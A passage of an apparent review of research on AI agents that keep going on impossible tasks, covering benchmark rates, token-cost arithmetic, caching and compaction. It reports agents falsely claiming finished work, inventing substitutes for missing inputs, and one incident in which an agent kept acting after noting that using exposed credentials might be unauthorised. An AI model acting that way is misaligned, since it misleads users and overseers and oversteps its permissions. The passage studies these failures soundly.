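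Chen and colleagues next trained the model on its own loops. They used each repeated call as an example to avoid and the next non-repeating call in the same run as the example to prefer. The share of runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than five, while the success rate stayed about the same. A program that blocked repeated calls did not reduce how often the model proposed them. The model proposed at least one in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker, compared with 69.8% without it.

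CodeGym tasks have solutions, and the definition of a loop excludes much of what an agent does when it looks for something that does not exist. For example, searches for "garage lamp" and "garage light" would not count as a repeat, even if both returned nothing, because their inputs differ.

### Is the loop or the model at fault?

Jin and colleagues blamed SAGE's failures on the observe-reason-act loop. *SimuHome* concludes instead that the main bottleneck is the models, not ReAct. In its tests, HiAgent, a framework that adds structured memory and planning, did better than ReAct on two kinds of scheduling request and worse on a third.

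That experiment used one model, GPT-4.1, and only scheduling requests that the agent could carry out, such as turning off a light when the dishwasher finishes. The researchers did not run HiAgent on impossible requests, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether ReAct prevents an agent from stopping.

The study's results on impossible requests are more useful. Every model ran in the same ReAct loop and used a `finish` action to give its final answer. The prompt told the model to say so if a room or device did not exist. The table gives success rates for seven of the 18 models, with 50 requests in each category. An agent succeeded if it recognised the problem and responded appropriately.

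| Model | Question about a missing device | Command to a missing device | Comfort request the room's devices cannot meet | Wrong clock time | Wrong finishing time | Impossible timing for several devices |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 92% | 50% | 100% | 92% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 72% | 56% | 94% | 76% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 88% | 44% | 12% | 34% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78% | 74% | 36% | 14% | 10% | 8% |
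| Qwen3-32B | 66% | 68% | 30% | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| Gemma3-4B | 32% | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across models running the same program, success on commands to missing devices ranged from 0% to 92%. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 did slightly better on these commands than on possible device commands, where they scored 86% and 84%. A ReAct loop therefore does not prevent a capable model from reporting a missing device, at least when the tools can prove its absence and the prompt asks for such a report. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

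The running times also count against the idea that a loop inevitably leads to exhaustive searching, since both models turned down impossible commands faster, on average, than they carried out possible ones. GPT-4.1 averaged 9.4 seconds on commands to missing devices and 22.9 seconds on possible commands, while GPT-5.1 averaged 54.3 and 78.6 seconds.

The prompts and software around the model are also partly responsible. Bonagiri and colleagues changed how often agents quit by rewording a prompt, and Chen and colleagues nearly doubled the share of runs with loops by summarising the history. Cheng and colleagues found that adding a separate planning step made agents more likely to stop. In *SimuHome*'s scheduling tasks, GPT-4.1 repaired at most 18.5% of its failed schedules in any category when asked to check them itself, but 56% to 67% when the system told it that a schedule had failed.

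The cycle of observing, reasoning and acting allows an agent to search endlessly but does not by itself cause it to. Whether it does depends on how the model was trained and on the prompt, tool results and history that the program gives it. Jin and colleagues' diagnosis does not explain why one model stops in the loop and another continues.

### Which explanations have experiments behind them?

Training is the explanation with the most direct support. When Shi and colleagues changed the training data, refusals changed too, and the fine-tuning in *SimuHome* extended the finding to two agents with tools. Applying the finding to commercial models remains an inference, because outsiders cannot repeat those models' training with different data.

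Researchers have also edited the agent's history to test its effect, but on tasks that have solutions. They measured wrong answers and identical calls, not the reworded searches that an impossible instruction tends to produce.

The evidence about the program that runs the agent is stronger for its prompt than for how it lets the agent stop. Bonagiri and colleagues showed that explicit rules about quitting change agents' behaviour, but they did not test impossible tasks. The effect of Inspect's continuation message is inferred from its wording, since UK AISI reports no comparison of runs with and without it.

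The claim that ambiguous search results keep agents going is the least tested. It follows from how searching works and fits individual failures, but none of these studies varied the tool while keeping the task the same. A direct test would give an agent the same request for a missing lamp, once with a complete list of devices and once with only a search box, and count the turns before it stopped.

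## How often do agents continue when they should stop?

In the largest direct test, by Cheng and colleagues, agents failed to stop on between a quarter and three quarters of impossible tasks, depending on the model. Cheng and colleagues counted any ending other than a clear refusal as a failure to stop, and no run lasted more than ten turns. Their figures therefore measure how often agents get an impossible task wrong, not how often they search without end.

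### Removing the tools that a task needs

It is hard to be sure that a task is impossible, because an agent may find a route that the designers of the test missed. Cheng and colleagues started with 2,327 tasks from four existing benchmarks, each with a fixed set of tools, and had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt them. If Sⱼ is the set of tools that model j used in a successful run, the critical tools C are those that every successful run shared:

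C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃

The researchers kept only tasks that all three models had completed, then made each one impossible by removing the tools that all three had used. For example, if the models completed a payment task with {`find_order`, `pay`}, {`list_orders`, `pay`} and {`find_order`, `check_balance`, `pay`}, the researchers would remove only `pay`, because no other tool appears in all three sets. This process produced 1,036 impossible tasks.

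Two people with experience of building agents checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that 268, or 94.7%, were impossible. In eight of the other 15, a remaining tool could do the job of the one removed. One of these tasks, for example, had lost a dictionary but still had a wiki and a search engine. If the sample is representative, even an agent with perfect judgement would continue on about 5% of the tasks, so the best possible score is not zero.

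### The false continue rate

The false continue rate is the share of impossible tasks on which the agent goes on instead of stopping:

false continue rate = P(agent treats the task as feasible | the task is infeasible)

The table shows how often nine models continued when they should have stopped. BFCL tests function calls, StableToolBench and API-Bank test the use of many kinds of online services, and τ-bench consists of customer-service conversations for shops and airlines. The average weights each benchmark equally, as Cheng and colleagues do. The last column uses their task counts to weight each task equally.

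| Model | BFCL | StableToolBench | API-Bank | τ-bench | Average | All tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | 13.0% | 21.7% | 35.5% | 23.5% | 21.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.8% | 31.0% | 15.2% | 25.2% | 24.3% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.8% | 42.0% | 43.5% | 67.3% | 44.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27.0% | 45.0% | 45.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28.8% | 40.7% | 55.4% | 93.5% | 54.6% | 43.6% |
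| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.4% | 44.3% | 48.9% | 99.1% | 55.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 38.4% | 47.7% | 59.2% | 86.0% | 57.8% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 37.8% | 61.7% | 53.3% | 91.6% | 61.1% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.7% | 68.7% | 79.9% | 97.2% | 73.9% | 65.4% |

τ-bench supplies only 107 of the tasks but a quarter of each average, and it raises most of them considerably. DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued on all but one of the τ-bench tasks, compared with 29% of those from BFCL. Cheng and colleagues suggest that long chains of tool calls and long conversations make a missing tool harder to notice. GPT-OSS-120B did no worse on τ-bench than elsewhere, however, so this difficulty does not affect every model.

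The prompt probably made the results better than they would be in an ordinary loop. It told every model to judge, before acting, whether the available tools were sufficient and, if not, to reply only with the word STOP and a short reason. It also ruled out workarounds and answers from memory. The nine-line loop contains no such instructions, so an agent running in it may continue more often. Cheng and colleagues did not test the models without the prompt.

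### What the agents did when they continued

The program ended any run after 10 to 15 turns, depending on the benchmark, but agents nearly always ended the run themselves before that. At most 1.2% of runs on BFCL and StableToolBench reached the limit, and none did on the other two benchmarks.

Cheng and colleagues also examined 100 cases in which an agent had continued. In 91 of them, the model went straight to a final answer without calling any of the tools the task required. The researchers say the agents completed these tasks correctly despite the missing tools, and suggest that the models had memorised answers from public benchmarks.

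The evidence for memorised answers is weak, though. The researchers list exactly as many "correct" completions as false continuations for every model on every benchmark, including 223 of each for GPT-5.5. That would mean every false continuation produced a correct answer and none failed, yet the researchers also report how many tokens the models spent before failing. Most likely, the "correct" completions are the false continuations counted again.

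The false continue rate also depends only on the agent's final reply. An agent that searches for eight turns and then reports that a tool is missing counts as having stopped, while one that answers from memory on its first turn counts as having continued.

### Reasoning and model size

Three of the Qwen models ran both with and without reasoning. Reasoning reduced the false continue rate from 75.7% to 61.1% for Qwen3.5-35B and from 72.4% to 57.8% for Qwen3.5-122B. For the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, it raised the rate from 40.0% to 44.7%, and almost all of that increase came from StableToolBench.

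Cheng and colleagues compared that model's replies and found that with reasoning, it tended to offer suggestions, such as other online services the user could try. Without reasoning, it more often replied briefly that it had no suitable tool. A user might learn from either reply that the agent could not do the job, so the scoring may explain part of the difference.

Cheng and colleagues report that Qwen models improved steadily with size, but Qwen3.5-27B did better than both the 35B and the 122B models. Those two use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so total size is a poor guide to how they compare with the 27B model.

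The false continue rate was 29.3% higher for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters than for the version with 70 billion. Among runs without tool calls, 63% to 76% of the larger model's ended with an explicit refusal, compared with 80% to 88% of the smaller model's. The larger model was more likely to offer a partial answer or a conditional suggestion.

### What continuing cost

GPT-5.5 used an average of 1,300 tokens on impossible tasks when it stopped and 6,000 when it continued. Across the nine models, continuing used between 2.3 times (GPT-OSS-120B) and 5.0 times (Qwen3.5-9B) as many tokens as stopping.

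The average cost of an impossible task depends on the false continue rate r, the cost of stopping s and the cost of continuing f:

average cost = (1 − r)s + rf

GPT-5.5 used an average of about 2,400 tokens on an impossible task. Qwen3.5-9B averaged about 7,000, using 1,800 when it stopped and 8,900 when it continued. The smaller model therefore used roughly three times as many tokens, largely because it stopped less often.

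The ratios are only a rough guide to what an agent would save by stopping. The tasks on which a model continued differed from those on which it stopped, and may have been longer or more complicated to begin with.

### Low rates and false stops

An agent that replied STOP to everything would have a false continue rate of zero. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, the two models with the lowest rates, also completed the fewest of the original, possible tasks (51.1% and 50.1%, against 56.5% to 59.6% for the other seven models). Part of this gap may come from agents stopping on possible tasks, but Cheng and colleagues do not report how often each model did so.

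A combined score measures the share of possible and impossible tasks that an agent handled correctly. GPT-5.5 still comes first, but scores range from 47.2% to 61.2%, a 14-point spread compared with 50 points for false continue rates.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, one possible and one impossible. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it completes the possible task and declines the impossible one, so an agent that always refuses or always acts scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of pairs correctly, and the average was 45.7%. Of the eight kinds of obstacle, missing tools were the easiest, with an average score of 67%, and conflicting evidence was the hardest, at 28%.

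GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro appear in both studies. When Liu and colleagues removed a necessary tool from tasks that a model could otherwise complete, GPT-OSS-120B failed to decline 18% of the time, GPT-5.5 22% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 43%. Their averages in the larger benchmark are 24%, 24% and 55%. Each category had only 30 to 39 pairs of possible and impossible tasks, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much worse than the other two in both studies. GPT-5.5 completed the original task and declined the impossible one in 75% of the pairs with a missing tool, so it was not refusing indiscriminately.

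### Recognising a problem without stopping

An agent can identify an obstacle and still mishandle the task. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 64 command-line tasks with an obstacle, such as a request to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The model identified the obstacle in 54 tasks (84%) but met the researchers' full standard in only 26 (41%). That standard also required it to avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task and give the correct reason. Two further baseline runs scored 45% and 53%, so a single run gives only a rough estimate.

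Chen, Hayashi and colleagues also mention a real incident from 2026 involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI investigated it and listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks among the contributing patterns. The agent had acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what agents do once they have enough information to see that their task is impossible. They ran agents on existing benchmarks, saved everything an agent had read up to that point, and prompted other models for the next action. One task was to sort a list of incidents by a nonexistent column, "Company eye". GPT-4o selected the "Company" column instead, another example of forced grounding.

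GPT-4o could have reported the problem, because it had one action for declaring a task infeasible and another for messaging the user. In every scenario with an impossible goal, the agent had at least one action like these.

A judging model gave full marks for reporting the problem, partial marks for looking further or waiting, and none for acting as if the task were possible. Zhang and colleagues published only the average score and the share of zeros, but if partial marks are worth half, the shares of full and partial marks can be calculated from these two figures. The table shows the results for seven of the 13 models.

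| Model | Acted as if the task were possible | Looked further or waited | Reported the problem |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 41% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 33% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 43% | 0% |

None of the six models left out of the table reported the problem more than 10% of the time, even though they had a way to report failure.

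The middle column best matches the behaviour that can become an endless search. But the test covers only one action, so some of these agents might have reported the problem on their next turn. The figures also do not show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected situations likely to cause mistakes. DeepSeek-reasoner's result is the least certain because some of the saved histories were too long for it to read.

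### Searching for answers that do not exist

A search tool gives a model something to try even when a question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes models less likely to decline to answer. Half of the 1,188 questions were unanswerable. Some were about things nobody can know yet, such as the winner of the 2030 World Cup. Others rested on a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out information needed to answer them. The study gave nine models the questions with and without a search tool, allowing up to ten searches per question.

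On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, a relative increase of 24.0%. It also reduced correct refusals on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%, a relative decrease of 12.8%.

Access to search had only a small effect on how often most of the models refused. Most of the fall in refusals came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose refusal rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The rates of the other eight models fell by an average of about 2.5 points, though Kimi-K2's rose slightly.

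The effect on cost was larger. Xie and colleagues calculated the cost of a question from the number of tokens the model wrote (g), the number it read (x) and the number of searches it made (n):

cost = g + 0.25x + 500n

Tokens Per Correctness is the total cost divided by the number of questions the model handled correctly, including correct refusals, so a lower score is better. If a model writes 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches twice, the cost is 1,700 per question. If it handles half of such questions correctly, its score is 3,400. Search doubled the average score, from 382 to 765.

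These numbers are still low. Multiplying a model's score by its share of correct responses gives its approximate resource use per question. For most of the nine models, this is less than the 500 that the formula adds for each search, so they must have searched less than once per question on average. The main test therefore shows some unnecessary searching but little that resembles an endless loop. A more elaborate system, o4-mini-deep-research, used far more resources, scoring about 38,900, more than 220 times as much as GPT-4o-mini without search.

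More reasoning also raised the cost without much benefit. Increasing o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled its cost score, from 517 to 1,492. Accuracy rose by half a point, and correct refusals fell by 1.2 points, or about seven questions.

Search quality mattered more. The researchers had six models search a current copy of Wikipedia and then a noisy collection of web pages with Wikipedia removed. The average cost per correct response was 3.6 times as high with the noisy collection, which they attribute to additional searches. Since only the source changed, this supports the idea that unhelpful results keep an agent searching. But the cost figures combine answerable and unanswerable questions, so they do not show how much of the extra searching was on unanswerable ones.

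The models were about as likely to decline when search results were poor, correctly refusing 50.1% of unanswerable questions with the noisy collection and 50.2% with Wikipedia. The content of the retrieved pages made a much larger difference. Models declined about 90% of the time or more when all the relevant evidence indicated that a question had no answer, but less than 20% of the time when all of it appeared to support an answer. Pages indicating that a question had no answer were rare, because people seldom write down that something is unknown.

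Telling the six models in the prompt that declining was a valid response also helped. It raised correct refusals from 50.2% to 60.2% and cut the average cost by about a quarter, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. This makes it more likely that the instruction to reply STOP also improved the results in the test with missing tools.

### Results for newer models

Newer models have replaced most of the models in these tests. OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra since GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5 also have successors. The search and impossible-goal tests used even older models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini.

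Newer models are not always better at stopping. Liu and colleagues found that successive Claude models improved by 13 points at declining impossible tasks, and successive Gemini models by 22 points. Successive GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing possible tasks but worse at declining impossible ones.

Companies report some progress. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model asks focused questions when missing information could change the outcome. Neither description includes a rate for impossible tasks.

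*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reports a small but more direct test. An agent that operates a computer attempted 50 tasks, 14 of them impossible, and correctly declared all 14 impossible. It also gave up on a possible task after finding that two photo-editing programs were not installed, although earlier runs had completed it. The researchers ran this version of the agent only once.

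*LifeVal* (2026) compared five OpenAI models on 169 everyday consumer tasks. GPT-5.2, the oldest, was the only one that ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. GPT-6 Astra had more failures in which it reported that it could not find or verify something. This suggests a shift from running out of tokens to stopping and reporting the problem, though a model that does this has stopped too early if the information was available.

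Stopping too soon can be the more common fault on long tasks. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents acting on behalf of patients in cases that required many steps, with a limit of 150 actions per run. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent called `finish` with required work still to do, and 219 reached the limit. All 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the limit, while a model called Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs. Agents clearly claimed the case was complete in 717 closing summaries, but 233 of these came from runs that had not achieved everything required.

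## How does each extra turn add to the cost, and when does the context window fill up?

Each time an agent searches again for a missing lamp, the cost includes reprocessing the results of all the earlier failed searches. In the example below, the model processes more than ten times as much text on the twentieth turn as on the first, even if the twentieth search returns nothing.

### The arithmetic of rereading

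Suppose a run starts with P tokens (the system prompt, tool descriptions and instruction) and each turn adds k tokens (the model's reply and the tool's result). On turn n, the model reads P + (n − 1)k tokens. Over N turns, it reads a total of:

T(N) = NP + kN(N − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of turns and the second roughly with its square, so doubling the length of a long run almost quadruples the reading.

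The table uses P = 3,000 and k = 1,500. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that a token is about three quarters of an English word, so each turn adds about 1,100 words.

| Turns | Tokens read on the last turn | Tokens read in total |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 4,500 | 7,500 |
| 5 | 9,000 | 30,000 |
| 20 | 31,500 | 345,000 |
| 84 | 127,500 | 5,481,000 |
| 665 | 999,000 | 333,165,000 |

An agent that lists the devices in the garage and reports on its second turn that there is no lamp reads 7,500 tokens. An agent that gives up after 20 turns reads 46 times as many. Cheng and colleagues measured a much smaller gap between stopping and continuing, but their runs were short.

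In practice, turns vary in how many tokens they add. The model reads a tool result from turn i on each of the N − i turns that follow, so a long result adds more tokens the earlier it arrives. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a large page of documentation about 25,000. An agent that opens the large page on the first of 20 turns reads it 19 times, which adds 475,000 tokens and more than doubles the total for the run. Opening it on turn 19 would add only 25,000.

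The starting prompt matters less because its cost grows only in proportion to the number of turns. Anthropic's browser tools, for example, add about 6,600 tokens to every request, or 132,000 over 20 turns.

### The context window as an accidental stop

The text that the model reads on its last turn has to fit in the context window. If the window holds W tokens, then P + (N − 1)k can be at most W, so:

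N ≤ 1 + (W − P)/k

With the same values of P and k, a window of 128,000 tokens allows 84 turns and a window of one million allows 665. The larger window is about eight times the size, but the agent reads about 61 times as many tokens in total before filling it. When P is small compared with W, this total is approximately W²/2k, so it grows with the square of the window size.

A small context window can fill within a few turns. In *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents*, Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer (2025) describe a ReAct agent that helps engineers at the chipmaker Infineon find out why chips fail. Two of the models they used had windows of about 8,000 tokens, which would allow only four turns in this example.

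The history can't fill the whole window. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, but OpenAI limits input to 922,000, which leaves room for the longest reply the model can write. In the example, that limit reduces the maximum from 699 turns to 613.

If the program does nothing to shorten the history, a full context window ends the run even when the model would have continued. This puts an unplanned limit on the number of turns, which depends on the length of the tool results and has little to do with how many searches are reasonable for a missing lamp.

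Shorter tool results can make an endless search more expensive if only a full context window ends the run. If each turn added 750 tokens instead of 1,500, the first 84 turns would cost about half as much. But the 128,000-token window would then allow 167 turns, and the agent would read 10.9 million tokens before filling it, compared with 5.5 million with 1,500-token turns.

### Prompt caching

Many providers offer prompt caching, which means they store text they have already processed and charge less when the program sends it again. For most of its models, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price to read cached text and 1.25 times the normal price to store text for five minutes.

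Let c be the price of rereading as a fraction of the normal price. Leaving aside the charge for storage, the input for a run costs as much as this number of full-price tokens:

[P + (N − 1)k] + c[(N − 1)P + k(N − 1)(N − 2)/2]

The first bracket covers text the model reads for the first time, and the second covers text it rereads. With c = 0.1, the 84-turn run costs as much as 0.66 million full-price tokens (0.69 million with the storage charge) instead of 5.5 million. The second bracket still contains the square of N, so the cost still grows quadratically. Caching doesn't free any space in the context window, which still fills at turn 84.

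The saving depends on which text the program caches. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* reports that its agent saves about 88% on the stable part of its system prompt by caching it. But in the 84-turn run, the starting prompt makes up less than 5% of the total input, so a program that cached only the prompt would still pay full price for the growing history. Anthropic also offers automatic caching, which covers the conversation as it grows.

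### The cost in money

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's prices as $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Reading a token from the cache therefore costs 2.5% of the normal input price. The table is based on the assumptions that storing text in the cache costs 1.25 times the input price, as it does for Anthropic's other models, and that the model writes 300 of the 1,500 tokens added on each turn.

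| Turns | Without caching | With caching | Share of cached cost due to rereading |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | $0.08 | $0.07 | 1% |
| 20 | $3.00 | $0.62 | 10% |
| 84 | $44.86 | $3.35 | 32% |
| 665 | $2,673.30 | $84.40 | 79% |

Caching keeps a moderately long search cheap: over 20 turns, most of the money goes on new text rather than rereading. By 665 turns, rereading accounts for most of the cost, even at a fortieth of the normal price.

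These figures assume that the cache never expires. If a tool takes longer than five minutes to respond, the program may have to store the entire history again. On the last of the 84 turns, that would cost $1.28, as much as storing all the text the first time. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge an extra $10 per 1,000 web searches, so 84 searches would add 84 cents.

The price of a very long run also varies between providers. Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a prompt of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000, whereas OpenAI doubles its input and cache rates for GPT-6 Astra when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists standard rates of $10 per million input tokens, $1 per million for cached input and $12.50 per million for storing text for 30 minutes. At those prices, input alone would cost about $560 for an agent that filled the model's maximum input. The agent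 would incur 95% of that cost after turn 180, when the higher rates begin.

### Measured costs of ReAct and its variants

*What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) measured how many tokens a ReAct agent uses and what several popular improvements add. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, had Wikipedia tools much like those in the original ReAct experiments, and could take up to seven steps per attempt. It answered 500 HotpotQA questions and checked 500 FEVER claims, three times each.

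Simhadri compared plain ReAct with four variants:

- TCAR checks the finished run and may rewrite the answer, without searching again.
- Majority voting runs the agent three times and takes the most common answer.
- CoT-SC also runs it three times, then has the model combine the results.
- Reflexion has the model criticise a failed attempt and try again, up to seven attempts in all.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | Tokens per question | FEVER accuracy | Tokens per claim |
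|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReAct | 38.3% | 9,162 | 62.2% | 3,508 |
| TCAR | 39.2% | 12,399 | 63.7% | 5,996 |
| Majority voting | 44.4% | 27,846 | 63.3% | 10,752 |
| CoT-SC | 42.8% | 35,398 | 66.7% | 15,037 |
| Reflexion | 46.0% | 46,567 | 78.4% | 18,715 |

Plain ReAct used about 9,000 tokens per HotpotQA question, or 24,000 per correct answer when the tokens used on wrong answers are included. Reflexion raised accuracy by 7.7 points but used five times as many tokens, which is about 486,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer.

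Using more tokens improved accuracy more when the task involved little searching. On GSM8K, school math problems for which the agent had only a calculator, TCAR raised accuracy by 10.2 points with 28% more tokens. On HotpotQA, it raised accuracy by less than a point with 35% more tokens. Rechecking the same evidence can correct an arithmetic mistake but cannot supply a fact that the search missed.

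Reflexion is the variant most like an agent that cannot give up. Simhadri's version compared each answer with the known correct one and stopped when they matched. If the agent never found the right answer, it normally used all seven attempts. Simhadri warns that Reflexion would be less accurate and more expensive in practice, because a real agent has no answer key.

In one set of 500 HotpotQA runs, the 10% with the lowest token use took fewer than 6,000 tokens each and got 72% right. The 10% with the highest token use took between 147,000 and 197,000 tokens each and got 8% right. The ten runs that used the most tokens were all wrong. Simhadri reports the same for the ten highest-token FEVER runs, but four of them also appear in a list of claims that only Reflexion solved, so that result is unreliable.

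Search loops were a sign of high cost, but they did not distinguish hopeless runs from successful ones. Among the costliest quarter of the HotpotQA runs, Simhadri's analysis found loops in 115 of the 117 that ended in a wrong answer and in all eight that ended in a right one. The questions in these runs were difficult in any case, and plain ReAct answered only 1.6% of them correctly.

Limiting where an agent looks can also reduce the cost. *BLAGENT* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) used a ReAct agent to find the file responsible for a software bug, examining only a short list of files that a retrieval program had selected. The system cost one-eighteenth as much as LocAgent, which explores a repository more freely, although the two also differ in other ways.

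### Compaction

Reflexion starts each attempt afresh, which greatly reduces the number of tokens the model reads. With the values of P and k used above, the model reads 367,500 tokens over seven separate runs of seven turns, compared with 1.9 million over one continuous run of 49 turns. Compaction similarly reduces the tokens read within a single run by replacing a long history with a short one.

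Tool results often take up 70% to 80% of a coding agent's token budget, according to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*. The agent it describes, OpenDev, shortens them in stages as its window fills:

| Share of window used | What the program does |
|---:|---|
| 70% | Records a warning but removes nothing |
| 80% | Replaces older tool results with pointers of about 15 tokens each |
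| 85% | Deletes the content of older results |
| 90% | Keeps only the most recent results |
| 99% | Saves the full history to a file and has a model summarise the middle of the conversation |

The early stages use little compute because they do not require a model to write a summary. They reduced the peak space that tool results took up by about 54%, and sessions of around 30 turns often never reached the final stage. Dobrovsky and colleagues' Infineon agent uses a simpler method, trimming the record of its earlier steps to half the context window.

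To see what compaction does to the total cost, suppose the program replaces the history with a summary of S tokens whenever the window fills. If m turns fit between one summary and the next, the model reads an average of:

P + S + k(m − 1)/2 tokens per turn

With a 128,000-token window and a 2,000-token summary, m is 83 and the average is 66,500 tokens per turn. With compaction, the total grows in proportion to the number of turns rather than its square. Over 665 turns, the model reads about 44 million tokens, plus about one million to produce the summaries. Without compaction, the same run in a million-token window would take 333 million.

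With compaction, a full context window no longer ends the run. An agent with a 128,000-token window would otherwise have to stop after reading 5.5 million tokens in total, but compaction lets it read that many again every 83 turns for as long as the model keeps calling tools. Unless the program also has a hard limit, the run ends only when the model stops calling tools, and the model has already failed to identify the task as impossible.

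### ReSum and searches that outgrow the window

*ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a form of compaction for agents that search the web. They tested such an agent on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are very hard to find online, and found that runs ending in a correct answer generally fitted in its 32,000-token window, while failed runs often exceeded it.

Wu and colleagues treat the context window as an obstacle that cuts off searches before they can succeed. That is reasonable for BrowseComp, where every question has an answer. On an impossible task, the same cut-off would be useful because it would end a search that could not succeed.

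In the ReAct baseline that ReSum is compared with, a run counts as a failure if it fills the context window without reaching an answer. In ReSum, a second model summarizes the history when the window is nearly full. The program then discards the history, and the agent continues from the original question and the summary. A full window therefore no longer ends the run, which continues until the agent answers or uses up a set number of tool calls (60 in most of the experiments).

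ReSum improved accuracy by an average of 4.5 points over ReAct without further training. The benefit was generally smaller with larger windows. On BrowseComp, ReSum raised the accuracy of the agent Tongyi-DeepResearch from 27.7% to 34.5% with a 32,000-token window and 40 tool calls. With a 128,000-token window and 120 calls, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 44.5%, so more than half the runs still failed.

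The extra cost is harder to judge because Wu and colleagues counted only runs that ended in a correct answer. In those runs, they say, ReSum typically used at most about twice as many tokens as ReAct. The count excludes failed searches, which are the ones that compaction prolongs and the most similar to an agent pursuing an impossible task.

### Does compaction erase the record of failed searches?

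An agent that has searched for a garage lamp under ten names and found nothing has good reason to conclude that there isn't one. If a summary keeps only what the agent found, it omits these failed searches, and the agent may start the search again.

ReSum's summary prompt could have this effect because it tells the model to leave out information that is "missing or unclear" and not to mention anything uncertain or insufficient. A model that followed these instructions literally might omit a search that returned nothing. Wu and colleagues also chose not to ask for a list of remaining gaps, partly because they worried it would trap agents in repeated checking. They saw summaries sometimes identify gaps anyway, but do not report how often agents repeated earlier searches after a summary.

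OpenDev initially keeps the evidence that a search failed. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes a short result stating explicitly that nothing was found, so that the agent can try something else. Later stages of compaction may replace that result with a pointer or a marker that reads "[pruned]". The agent could then see that it had searched, but not that the search had failed. After a full summary, the agent can still find the details in the saved history if it decides to look. OpenDev also indexes the files that the agent has read, created, modified or deleted, but a search for something that does not exist fits none of these categories.

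Discarding old text can produce worse results than ending the run. Wu and colleagues tested a method that kept only the most recent 22,000 tokens whenever the window filled. Compared with ending the run at the limit, this lowered their largest WebSailor agent's accuracy from 45.0% to 40.1% on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and from 12.8% to 10.3% on BrowseComp. The two smaller agents, however, mostly improved.

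The most direct evidence comes from the CodeGym experiment by Chen, Singh and colleagues. The agent repeated itself more often when the program summarised the agent's history, though the tasks had solutions. Adding failed searches to the summary might prevent some of that repetition, but not all of it, because the agent also repeated calls that were still in its context.

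## Does a limit on turns or spending solve the problem?

A hard limit guarantees that a run ends, even if the model never detects that the garage has no lamp. Programs that compact the history need one most, because a full context window no longer stops them. But the limit has to cover every way the agent can repeat itself, and it stops a long but possible task just as it stops an impossible one.

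### Turns, tool calls, time, tokens and money

A program can cap any of five quantities, but each cap leaves other costs free to grow.

| What the program caps | What can still add to the cost |
|---|---|
| Turns | Several tool calls in one turn, or very long tool results |
| Tool calls | Model calls that request no tool |
| Time | Fast calls, or many calls at once |
| Tokens | Tools with their own charges, such as web search |
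| Money | Charges that the program does not count, such as rented cloud machines |

Frameworks mostly cap the number of passes through the agent's loop. Hou and colleagues list `max_iterations` in LangChain, `max_iter` in CrewAI, `max_turns` in OpenAI's Agents SDK, and a recursion limit in LangGraph. LangChain's documentation warns that disabling its limit may cause an infinite loop.

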